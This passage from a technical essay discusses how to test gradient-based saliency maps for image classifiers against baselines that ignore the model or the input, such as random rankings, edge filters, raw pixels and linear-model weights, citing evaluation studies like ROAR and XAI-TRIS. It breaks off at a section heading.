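# Comparing input gradient attributions with baselines that ignore the model or the input

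## Input gradients, baseline attributions and the reason for comparing them

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a label. When the classifier is a deep neural network, nobody can tell from its millions of weights why it labelled a particular photograph "goldfinch". Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built feature attribution methods, which score or rank each pixel in an image by its supposed importance to the network's answer. People use the results, usually displayed as heatmaps, to look for biased predictions, debug models and support decisions in fields such as medical diagnosis.

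The input gradient is one of the earliest of these methods, and many later ones build on it. It ranks pixels by how strongly the network's output responds to a tiny change in each. The usual way to test whether this ranking is informative about the network is to compare its score with those of baseline attributions, which are rankings made without the network or without regard to the image. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found image benchmarks on which the gradient did no better than a random ranking, and others on which it did worse.

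### From logits to a ranking

For each input, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. A softmax then usually turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Gradient maps are generally computed from the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

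The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the predicted class's logit with respect to each input coordinate. Each derivative is the slope of the logit along that coordinate at the given image. The ranking orders coordinates by the absolute value of their derivatives, largest first. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all the derivatives in a single pass. Colour images require one more choice because each pixel has three values. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of the three magnitudes as the pixel's score, whereas Shah and colleagues did not group the channels.

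A case small enough to do by hand has three pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and two classes:

cat(x) = 3·min(x₁, 0.5) − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃

dog(x) = x₂ + 0.3

For the image (0.4, 0.1, 0.8) the cat logit is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the dog logit is 0.4, so the prediction is "cat". The slopes of the cat logit for pixels 1, 2 and 3 are 3, −2 and 0.5, so the pixels rank in that order by absolute value of the slope.

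If pixel 1 is brightened to 0.9, the cat logit rises to 1.7 and the prediction is still "cat", but the first term no longer changes with small changes to pixel 1. The gradient is now (0, −2, 0.5), so pixel 1 ranks last. Yet blacking out pixel 1 lowers the cat logit from 1.7 to 0.2, below the dog logit, and changes the prediction. Blacking out either of the other two pixels leaves "cat" well ahead.

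This is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks as well as toy examples. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a network that classifies photographs, as an image fades in from a blank one. The output for the correct class rises early and is barely changing by the time the image is complete.

### Assumption (A), and why a good-looking map does not support it

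The original argument for sorting pixels by the size of the slope came from linear models. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, the slope along each pixel is its weight, and Simonyan and colleagues considered it easy to see that the size of the weight gives the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. The approximation holds only near that image, so the size of the slope may not give the pixel's importance, as with pixel 1 in the brightened example.

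Shah and colleagues stated the missing step explicitly as assumption (A), that coordinates with larger input gradients are more relevant to the model's prediction than those with smaller ones. Other methods also need some version of this assumption. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. (A) fails for one input in the three-pixel example, but that is not evidence that it often fails for trained networks. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between networks and datasets.

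A heatmap that traces the outline of an object, such as a bird, may not show what the network detected. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the maps of several attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, which requires neither a model nor training data. Some of the maps were strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. Photographs are full of outlines, so almost anything that picks out outlines will look sensible. For some methods, the shape of the bird remained visible even after the experimenters replaced many of the network's learned weights with random ones, though the plain gradient did change.

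An odd-looking map is no easier to interpret than a plausible one. In one example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, integrated gradients highlights the green background of a goldfinch photograph. The network may use foliage to recognise goldfinches, or the method may have failed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation. A viewer who judges by plausibility reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

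### What a lone score leaves unknown

Scoring attribution maps is better than judging them by eye, but there is no ground truth to score them against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Evaluators therefore use proxies, such as how well a map locates the labelled object, or how accurate a classifier can be when it sees only the top-ranked pixels. A map made without access to the network can score well above zero on proxies like these.

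Random baselines sometimes score surprisingly high. Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in every image of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained a new network on what was left. It still reached 63.53% accuracy, against 76.68% on intact images. If an attribution method chose which 10% of pixels to keep and a new network trained on those reached 62%, the method would have done slightly worse than random selection, even though 62% might look impressive without that baseline.

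It is also hard to tell how much the gradient contributed to early localisation results. Simonyan and colleagues entered a gradient-based method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the task was to draw a box round the object, and got a top-5 error of 46.4%. They compared this with the winner's 29.9% and the 50.0% of their own entry a year earlier. Their method used the most and least salient pixels to seed a colour segmentation, then drew the box round the largest connected region. The result therefore depended partly on the segmentation and partly on the classifier, which supplied the five candidate labels. It may also have benefited from photographers' tendency to put their subject in the middle. Neither comparison isolates the gradient's contribution, because both figures come from complete localisation systems. A more useful comparison would have been a box in the middle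 of every image, given the same candidate labels.

Input gradients were used as attributions before it became common to compare them with such baselines. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined explanation vectors as gradients of class probabilities and tested them on iris measurements and handwritten digits. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet four years later. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) included an early control. Its "pointing game" checks whether the highest point of a map lands on the object, and one of the methods compared always pointed at the centre of the image. Hooker and colleagues then included a random ranking and an edge filter in a large benchmark, as a lower bound that they expected every interpretability method to beat. Shah and colleagues kept the random ranking and added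 the attributions of linear models, which are the same for every image. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark with known correct answers, used four controls: two edge filters, uniform noise and the rectified image itself.

### Two questions to ask of any attribution

Each of these rankings is computed without something an explanation should need. We can classify them by whether they use the trained network being explained and whether they use the particular input.

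| Attribution | Uses the trained network? | Uses the particular input? | What a lead over it would credit to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | No | No | Some information beyond a guess |
| Edge filter | No | Yes | Something beyond the outlines in the picture |
| Raw input (pixel values read as importance) | No | Yes | Something beyond brightness |
| Centre map | No | No | Something beyond the usual position of objects |
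| Weights of a linear model | No, but uses another trained model | No | Something beyond one fixed map learned from labelled data |
| Input gradient | Yes | Yes | |

Two rows need a comment. Hooker and colleagues draw a random ranking that depends only on the image's number of pixels. If they draw a new ranking for each image, the rankings differ, but not because of what the images show. The linear model, by contrast, has learned from the same labelled examples as the network, so its weights can reflect which positions tend to matter for the task. But those weights stay the same wherever the object appears in an image.

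No row in the table describes an attribution that depends on the model but not on the input. The gradient of a linear classifier would be one example. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which Adebayo and colleagues use as an illustration, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) at every input. The average of a deep network's gradients over a whole dataset would be another example.

Comparing the gradient with an edge filter is perhaps the cleanest way to test the role of the network, because both start from the same image and only the gradient uses the learned weights. Comparing the gradient with a fixed map tests whether it helps to tailor the ranking to the image. However, a centre map also ignores the network, so a gap between it and the gradient could have either source. It is also useful to compare the baselines with one another. If a centre map beats a random ranking by a wide margin, the margin measures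 how much of the score can be obtained from the layout of the dataset alone.

A baseline can also expose a bad evaluation criterion. Some evaluators reward explanations for being stable, meaning that they change little when the input changes a little. Shah and colleagues point out that a constant map is stable but lacks fidelity to the model. Such a map ignores the input, yet it gets a perfect score when stability is the only criterion.

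### Two words with more than one meaning

"Model-agnostic" usually describes a method that can explain any model because it treats the model as a black box. LIME, the standard example, feeds altered inputs to the model and fits a simple approximation to the outputs. Such a method depends entirely on the model, whereas a model-agnostic baseline doesn't use the model. Clark and colleagues use the term in both senses in one article, for some of the sixteen explanation methods they test and for the four controls they test them against. Elsewhere they call the controls "model-ignorant", which is clearer.

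The word "baseline" has two meanings here. In the literature on integrated gradients, it means the blank input from which the method starts, often a black image. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) describes this input as a "neutral" stimulus. Changing this input, which is better called a reference input, changes the explanation. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient along the path by the difference between the pixel and its reference value, so with a black reference every black pixel gets an importance of zero, even if the object itself is black. A baseline attribution is a separate map with which the explanation is compared, so replacing it leaves the explanation unchanged.

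*Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses "baseline" in a third sense, to mean the values that evaluators substitute for some pixels when they measure how a network's output responds. The choice of values favours some attribution methods over others, and even with a simple linear model, the best method differs between common choices.

### Three things an explanation might be right about

A score also has to measure something specific. An explanation may aim to identify the pixels that drive this network's output, the pixels from which some classifier could learn the label, or the pixels a person would point to if asked where the object is.

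The pixels a person would mark as the object, the pixels that are evidence for its label, and the pixels a network uses can all differ. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, study systems that learn to find objects from image labels alone. Photographs of ducks show a lot of water and few feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for the label "duck" than a patch showing a duck's foot. A person marking the duck would include the feet and leave out the water, but a map of informative pixels would rank the water above the feet. Choe and colleagues prove that in such a case no cut-off applied to the true class probabilities recovers the object. The network might use neither the water nor the feet and rely on the head alone.

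A model can also use a pixel that carries no information about the label by itself. Suppose pixel 1 records the signal plus the lighting, and pixel 2 records only the lighting. The sensible model computes x₁ − x₂ to cancel the lighting, so its gradient is (1, −1) and both pixels get the same rank by magnitude. Statisticians call pixel 2 a suppressor variable. The gradient correctly shows that the model uses pixel 2, but Clark and colleagues would count that pixel as a false positive, because they call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Both standards are valid, and an evaluator has to choose one before judging the gradient.

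The reverse case is just as common. Images are redundant, as the 63.53% figure suggests, and a network may ignore many pixels that another network could have used to learn the label. Clark and colleagues concede that a model that uses only some of the informative pixels is equally correct.

Assumption (A) is formally about relevance to the model's prediction, but Shah and colleagues also phrase it in terms of discriminative, task-relevant features, which is closer to a claim about the data. Their test, like that of Hooker and colleagues, trains new models on the selected pixels, so it directly measures how informative those pixels are. Inferring what the original network used requires the further assumption that the retrained models learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues name as the major limitation of the approach.

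## Choosing baselines that ignore the model

A baseline that doesn't use the trained network shows how high a score is possible without it. Evaluators usually choose a random ranking, an edge filter, or the image's pixel values. These use different amounts of information from the image, so some are harder to beat than others.

### How to build them

To make a random ranking, an evaluator gives every pixel an independent random number and sorts the pixels by it. The ranking contains no information about the network, the image or the label, and its expected score is often easy to work out. If 512 of an image's 4,096 pixels are known to matter, on average 12.5% of a random selection will be among those 512. On DiffROAR, the retraining score that Shah and colleagues use, a random ranking has an expected score of zero.

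In tests against known important pixels, a random ranking is the easiest of the three baselines to beat. The important pixels usually belong to an object, and objects tend to be brighter, darker or sharper than their surroundings. Any map that slightly favors bright or sharp places will beat a random ranking, even if the preference doesn't come from the network. Losing to a random ranking is therefore a serious failure, but beating one is little evidence that a map reflects what the network computes.

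An edge filter computes each pixel's score from the brightness of its neighbours, using fixed weights. The Sobel filter estimates how steeply brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom, then combines the two slopes. The Laplace filter estimates the second derivative, in its simplest form by adding up the four adjacent pixels and subtracting four times the middle pixel. Where a dark area (0) meets a bright one (1) at a straight vertical edge, the Laplace filter gives an absolute value of 1 to the pixels on either side of the edge and 0 to everything else. If brightness rises steadily across the image, the Laplace output is 0 throughout, but the Sobel output is not. Both filters show where the picture changes but not which changes matter for the label. They are an obvious comparison for gradients because, as Adebayo and colleagues found, some saliency maps look strikingly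 like edge-detector output.

The raw-input baseline uses the absolute pixel values as importance scores, so its ranking depends on how the image is encoded. If 0 stands for black and 1 for white, the brightest pixels rank first. If the values are centred on zero, very dark and very bright pixels both rank high and mid-grey ranks last. Swapping the first encoding so that 0 stands for white and 1 for black reverses the ranking but doesn't change the absolute output of an edge filter.

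### Matching the spatial grain

Two pixel selections of the same size can score very differently because one is scattered and the other clumped. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured this effect with two baselines that use no information about the network. One removes random single pixels, and the other removes a random rectangle of the same total area. They applied each to CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, then trained a new network on the damaged images and measured its accuracy. This is the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) of Hooker and colleagues, in which an attribution scores better when accuracy is lower.

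| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removing random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy after removing a random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a convolutional network, which processes small patches, can fill in scattered gaps. Even with 90% of the pixels removed at random, a 5 × 5 patch has only about a 7% chance (0.9 to the power 25) of losing all its pixels. Removing a solid rectangle instead leaves the network no nearby pixels to fill in the gap from.

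Part of the rectangle's effect comes from its position, though. A rectangle that covers more than half of an image always includes the centre, where photographers tend to put the bird. At high removal rates, the random rectangle is therefore partly a centre map, which is a different baseline.

Song and colleagues got cleaner evidence by altering finished attribution maps. They either smoothed the maps with a Gaussian filter or replaced each value with the largest one in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Neither step uses the network, so by the data processing inequality from information theory, neither can add information about it. Yet across three datasets, nine attribution and baseline maps and three removal rates, Gaussian smoothing improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 74. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM,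 whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

They also prove, with a two-pixel example, that an attribution containing no information about the model can score better than a faithful one. Suppose the label equals the first pixel and the second is irrelevant. If an attribution faithfully identifies which pixel a model uses, ROAR will sometimes remove the second pixel, and the label can still be read from the first. A constant map that always selects the first pixel for removal gets a perfect ROAR score for every model.

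Among the unblurred maps, differences in total variation (how often and how sharply a map changes between adjacent pixels) accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal rate. Smoothness is not necessarily the cause in every case, because objects are contiguous and an attribution that found them would also tend to produce clumps. But the result does mean that a smooth attribution can beat scattered random pixels for a reason unrelated to the network. In a test that keeps the selected pixels and discards the rest, scattered pixels should have the advantage instead, since they preserve a coarse version of the whole picture.

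The remedy is a random baseline whose pixels clump together about as much as the attribution's. One option is to select many small random squares, which avoids having a single large rectangle cover the centre. Another is smoothed noise, where the evaluator gives each pixel a random number, blurs the result and ranks the blurred values. A wider blur makes larger clumps, so the evaluator can adjust it until the baseline's total variation equals that of the gradient map. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores, and matching it is a natural next step. Single random pixels may already be close to a plain input gradient, which is usually speckled, but they are a poor match for SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

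If nobody retrains the network, scattered removal can do more damage than orderly removal. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes this to the pattern that random removal leaves behind, which the network may treat as something to classify. In one of its examples, experimenters removed parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and a standard classifier called it a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, whichever parts they removed. A random baseline in such a test may look strong only because its holes form a misleading pattern.

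The way evaluators fill the holes also affects the score. If they use one fixed colour, the shape of the removed region stays visible, and an edge filter's selection may leave the object's outline on the image. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, fill each hole with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which makes removed pixels much harder to distinguish from original ones. The score is still sensitive to grain, however. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with this procedure, Gaussian smoothing improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

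### XAI-TRIS: baselines against known answers

Removal tests infer importance from accuracy. Clark and colleagues built XAI-TRIS to compare each map directly with the pixels that carry the label. Each of its datasets has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, showing one or two tetrominoes (shapes made of four square blocks, as in Tetris) on a background unrelated to the class. The pixels in the shapes count as important. In the two tasks where each image shows one shape in a fixed place, the pixels where the other shape would appear also count, because their emptiness is just as informative.

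The three backgrounds are white noise, in which every pixel is independent; correlated noise, which is white noise blurred with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide; and photographs from ImageNet. In three of the four tasks, an image is α times the shape plus (1 − α) times the background, so a larger α makes the shape more visible.

| Task | What separates the two classes | α on white noise, correlated noise and photographs |
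|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | 0.03, 0.02, 0.1 |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, which scale the background instead of adding to it | 0.64, 0.04, 0.3 |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L in a random position and rotation | 0.575, 0.375, 0.6 |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |

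Clark and colleagues chose each α so that their models would reach at least 80% accuracy on average. They trained a multi-layer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) and a convolutional network on all four tasks, and a linear model on the linear task, the only one it can solve. They ran sixteen explanation methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and several versions of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using an idea from game theory. They scored all the baselines described above, including both edge filters, alongside these methods.

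They used three scores. Precision is the fraction of the k top-ranked pixels that are important, where k is the number of important pixels. Importance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total importance that falls on important pixels. The third score is based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the importance in the map would have to move to cover the important pixels exactly. The last two scores penalize a map little for marking only some of the important pixels.

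No method was always best. Most methods beat the baselines on precision in most settings, but on the other two scores the baselines often matched the explanation methods and sometimes beat them. The Laplace filter beat nearly all of the methods on the moving-shape and XOR tasks when the background was correlated noise. With moving shapes, it ranked first against explanations of the multi-layer perceptron and close to first against those of the convolutional network.

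The way the images were made largely explains this. The correlated background varies over about 10 pixels, and the edges of the shapes over about 1.5. Second derivatives shrink with the square of the width, so for equal changes in brightness the Laplace filter responds roughly 40 times as strongly to the shape's edge as to the background. This advantage disappears on white noise, because every pixel differs from its neighbours. The result is still a little surprising, because a map that traced only the outline of a shape got the lowest earth mover's score of the four idealised maps that Clark and colleagues tried.

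Clark and colleagues advise taking the moving-shape results with "a pinch of salt" because the models needed a large α to learn that task, which made the shapes far more visible than most objects of interest in real images. This caveat applies less to the XOR task, where α was only 0.1 on correlated noise. The shapes there were faint, but the background was smooth, so a filter could still detect their edges.

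If the filter succeeds because of sharp edges, it should do worse on objects without them. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) provide that test in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They used brain scans containing three to five artificial lesions with soft boundaries, and a convolutional network that distinguished compact lesions from irregular ones. Both of their measures are errors, so lower is better. One of them, the mass error, is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions.

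| Map | Earth mover's error | Mass error |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 |

The gradient now scores better than both filters, as expected, but it beats the Laplace filter by 0.007 on the first measure, while scores vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The published comparison has no random map, so it does not show how much better than chance any of these scores are. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only importance values above 0.9, the mass error of both filters rose to 1.000, so almost none of their strongest responses touched a lesion. The plain gradient's mass error was 0.804 and varied greatly between images.

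### Suppressor variables

Correlated backgrounds also cause a problem for explanation methods that is unrelated to edges. A pixel inside a tetromino records the shape plus background noise, and a pixel just outside records only noise. The blur makes the two noise values similar. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and each has a variance of 1. Subtracting 0.9 times the outside pixel from the inside one lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the shape's signal intact. A well-trained model will therefore give the outside pixel a large negative weight, even though that pixel alone is unrelated to the label. The outside pixel is a suppressor variable, like the pixel that recorded only the lighting in the earlier example.

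The models in XAI-TRIS seem to use their backgrounds this way. On the linear task, the linear model averaged 89.7% accuracy on white noise with α at 0.03, and 100% on correlated noise with α at 0.02. The fainter shape was easier to classify, which makes sense if the model cancels the background. Explanation scores, however, were lower on correlated noise in most settings. When Gjølbye and colleagues held α fixed on the XOR task and gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise, the scores of all the established methods also got worse.

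Researchers disagree about whether those methods made a mistake. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed the rule that Clark and colleagues follow, which counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The practical argument for this rule is based on how people read heatmaps. Gjølbye and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a second, unaffected region to subtract noise. A doctor who sees both regions highlighted may conclude that both are diseased.

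The argument against this is that the model does use the second region. If the recording from that region failed, the predictions would get worse, and someone responsible for the system would want to know beforehand that they depend on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) accept in *Feature salience* that importance given to suppressors could reflect what a model has learned, but they hold that only importance given to informative features is useful for quality assurance. The example of a failed recording suggests that this view is too strict.

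The association rule is the wrong standard for assumption (A), which concerns relevance to the model's prediction. It also biases comparisons in favor of baselines such as edge filters. An accurate gradient has to mark suppressors, because the model uses them to cancel noise, while an edge filter has no learned weights for this and does not mark suppressors in a smooth background. When the Laplace filter outperforms the gradient on correlated noise, part of the margin may come from penalizing the gradient for correctly marking suppressors. Evaluators can limit the problem by reporting white-noise results separately, since independent background pixels cannot act as suppressors.

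Gjølbye and colleagues show how prominent a suppressor can become in a gradient. Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a nuisance d. The three inputs are

x₁ = s₁ + d,  x₂ = s₂ − d,  x₃ = d,

and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂, because the nuisance cancels. Differentiating with respect to each input and substituting the signals gives the gradient

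(s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

If the signals have opposite signs, say 1 and −1, the third entry is the largest in magnitude. The gradient therefore ranks the suppressor first for every input in the class where the signs differ, and for none in the class where they agree. An evaluator who follows the association rule would judge the gradient's top choice wrong for half of the data, although the classifier is perfect and the gradient describes it exactly.

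Their remedy, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as the one LIME produces. It then measures how strongly each feature covaries with the approximation's output across nearby training examples. When the output is x₁ − x₂ and the nuisance cancels, only the signal remains. Only x₁ covaries with the signal, so PatternLocal turns the weights (1, −1) into an explanation proportional to (1, 0). In the three-input example, the same procedure gives the suppressor zero importance.

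That zero depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because the derivation uses the covariances of the full dataset and a narrow neighbourhood has different covariances. As a round neighbourhood shrinks, its features become uncorrelated and their variances become equal, so the procedure returns the original weights, including the suppressor's.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks, but with moving shapes on correlated noise it only matched or trailed the Sobel and Laplace filters. It also had an advantage because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned its settings over 200 trials to match the known answers on validation images, whereas the filters and the plain gradient had no settings to tune. On the brain scans, its earth mover's error was 0.166, worse than both filters. Counting only importance above 0.9 reduced the error to 0.102,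 the best of all the methods, so its rank on the scans depended on the cut-off.

### Multiplying by the input

Many methods multiply a gradient by the image and display the product. Gradient × input does this directly, and integrated gradients does it when its reference input is black. The score of pixel i is |gᵢ| × |xᵢ|, where xᵢ is the pixel value and gᵢ is the gradient or, for integrated gradients, its average along the path.

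The raw-input baseline is the second factor in gradient × input. If the gradient had the same magnitude everywhere, the product would rank the pixels exactly as the raw image does. In real networks the gradient varies, but often as speckle with little visible structure, so multiplying it by a picture of a bird produces what looks like a speckled version of the same picture.

For the three-pixel classifier from the previous section, multiplying the gradient by the input changes the pixel ranking. For the image (0.4, 0.1, 0.8), the gradient was (3, −2, 0.5), which ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3 by magnitude. The products are 1.2, −0.2 and 0.4, so pixel 3 moves up to second place because it is bright. If we store the same picture with 1 for black and 0 for white, and adjust the classifier to give the same outputs, the gradient changes sign but keeps its magnitudes, so its ranking stays the same. The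 pixel values become (0.6, 0.9, 0.2) and the products have magnitudes 1.8, 1.8 and 0.1, so pixel 3 drops to last even though the picture and the classifier's behaviour are unchanged.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tried this reversal on convolutional networks trained on photographs of cats and dogs. In the three training conditions, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. With the usual encoding, all five attribution methods gave the pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance, however the network was trained. When they reversed the encoding and retrained, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three conditions. The raw image reverses in the same way. The other two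 methods, deconvolution and LRP-αβ, still highlighted the watermark, as a Laplace filter would.

In the original encoding, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance for the attribution methods, compared with 51% for the raw image and 39% for the Laplace filter. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread during training explained only 2% to 3%, although the networks had clearly learned to use it when it was informative. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) once the watermark no longer went with dogs. An evenly spread watermark can still act as a suppressor, so some importance there would be legitimate, but this does not explain why the watermark's importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks. The experiment tested methods built on gradients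 but did not include the plain input gradient, so it is not evidence about the gradient itself.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients with and without the multiplier to isolate its effect. They replaced the weights of Inception, an image classifier, with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third layer on, but with it they still resembled the picture and their structural similarity to the original map was almost twice as high. Rank correlation, however, dropped to near zero for both versions as soon as the first layer was random, so the apparent size of the effect depends on the measure of similarity.

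The multiplier made little difference in a text classifier that represents each word as a list of numbers. The experimenters added up the scores within each word, which probably cancelled most of the multiplier's effect. For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the explanation with and without the multiplier. Scoring the raw image as well would show how much of any gain could have come from the image alone.

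## Choosing baselines that ignore the input

An attribution map should explain one prediction about one image, so it should do better than a map that is the same for every image. Shah and colleagues took their fixed map from a linear model. Other fixed maps average a network's attributions across images or favour the centre, and each type tests something slightly different.

### The weights of a linear model

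A linear classifier with a single output computes

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Raising xᵢ by δ raises s by wᵢδ, whatever the pixel values are. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is therefore wᵢ, so the gradient is the weight vector for every input. Nothing saturates, unlike in the earlier cat example. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2017) points out that reading importance off a linear model's coefficients is simple and common.

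The map is only fixed if the evaluator uses the plain gradient of the logit. Gradient × input gives wᵢxᵢ, which changes with the image. The gradient of a class's log-probability can change too. For class c it is

w_c − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_K w_K),

where w_k is now the whole weight vector of class k and p_k is that class's softmax probability. The probabilities depend on the input, so with three or more classes the ranking can as well. With two classes, the expression for class 1 reduces to p₂(w₁ − w₂), which changes in size from one input to the next but always ranks the pixels in the same order.

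The ranking also depends on the units of the input. Many training pipelines divide each pixel by its standard deviation σᵢ. If the model's weight on the rescaled pixel is vᵢ, its slope with respect to the original pixel is vᵢ/σᵢ. A corner pixel with v = 0.1 and σ = 0.01 then has a larger slope (10) than a central pixel with v = 1 and σ = 0.25 (4). The evaluator should differentiate the linear model and the network with respect to the same version of the input, or the comparison will partly reflect the difference in scaling. Pixels that are zero in every training image cause a smaller problem. Their weights don't affect the training predictions, so they stay at their random starting values unless weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks them.

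### What the linear model learns from labels

Linear weights ignore the input, but they carry much more information than a random ranking. We can work out the difference on a small artificial dataset from Shah and colleagues. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, holds the label, which is +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A linear model can get every label right by adding up the first five coordinates. When Shah and colleagues trained one, its gradient suppressed the five useless coordinates and did not distinguish among the useful ones.

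The informative coordinate is therefore always among this model's top five, whereas a random ranking puts it there half the time. If we select only one coordinate and break ties at random, ranking by the linear weights selects the informative one for 20% of inputs, compared with 10% for a random ranking.

A gradient that beats a random ranking but only ties with linear weights may therefore contain real information about the task, but nothing beyond what one fixed map provides. The linear baseline is weaker when the label depends on how pixels combine, as in the XOR task of XAI-TRIS. A linear model cannot learn such a label, so its weights may be little better than noise. Evaluators should report the linear model's accuracy next to its attribution score so that readers can judge how strong the baseline was.

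### One map per class

A linear classifier with K classes has one weight vector for each logit. The gradient of the predicted class's logit is that class's weight vector, so there are up to K different maps. All images with the same predicted class get the same map, but the baseline still depends on the input through the prediction.

That dependence can give the class away. Take a classifier with four pixels and two classes:

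A(x) = 5x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃

B(x) = x₂ + 4x₃ + 5x₄

Suppose an evaluator keeps each image's two top-ranked pixels and blanks out the rest. Images predicted to be A keep pixels 1 and 2, and images predicted to be B keep pixels 3 and 4. A model retrained on these images can infer the original prediction from the positions of the blanks, even if the remaining pixel values are useless.

The model's predictions also don't fully determine the maps. If we subtract 2.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) from both logits, their difference, the predictions and the softmax probabilities all stay the same. But the weights for A become (2.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2.5), and those for B are the same with the signs reversed. Both classes now rank pixels 1 and 4 first, so the map no longer reveals the class. Weight decay favours this version, in which each pixel's weights sum to zero across classes, because it has the smallest sum of squared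 weights. An evaluator can get the same result by subtracting the mean weight vector from every class's weights. This always gives two classes the same ranking, but with more classes the rankings will usually still differ.

The evaluator can average the linear model's absolute weights over the classes to get one map for the whole dataset. This map ignores the input completely but loses class-specific information. Scoring both the averaged map and the per-class maps is worthwhile because the difference shows how much the baseline gains from using the predicted class. The per-class map is arguably the fairer comparison, since the network's gradient also uses the predicted class. However, if the evaluator selects the per-class map using the network's prediction, the baseline depends on the network and is no longer model-agnostic.

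It is unclear whether Shah and colleagues used one linear attribution map per class or a single map for all inputs. Their four image benchmarks have ten classes each, and they define the gradient ranking by the predicted label's logit, which would give a linear model ten maps. Yet they call the linear attributions "input-agnostic", which suggests a single map. Their description of the experiments does not settle the question, and the README for their public code does not mention the linear baseline. The single linear-model curve they plot for each dataset fits either version, because each point is calculated from the whole test set. The ambiguity does not arise on their artificial dataset, since a single output is enough for two classes.

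### Average, centre and swapped maps

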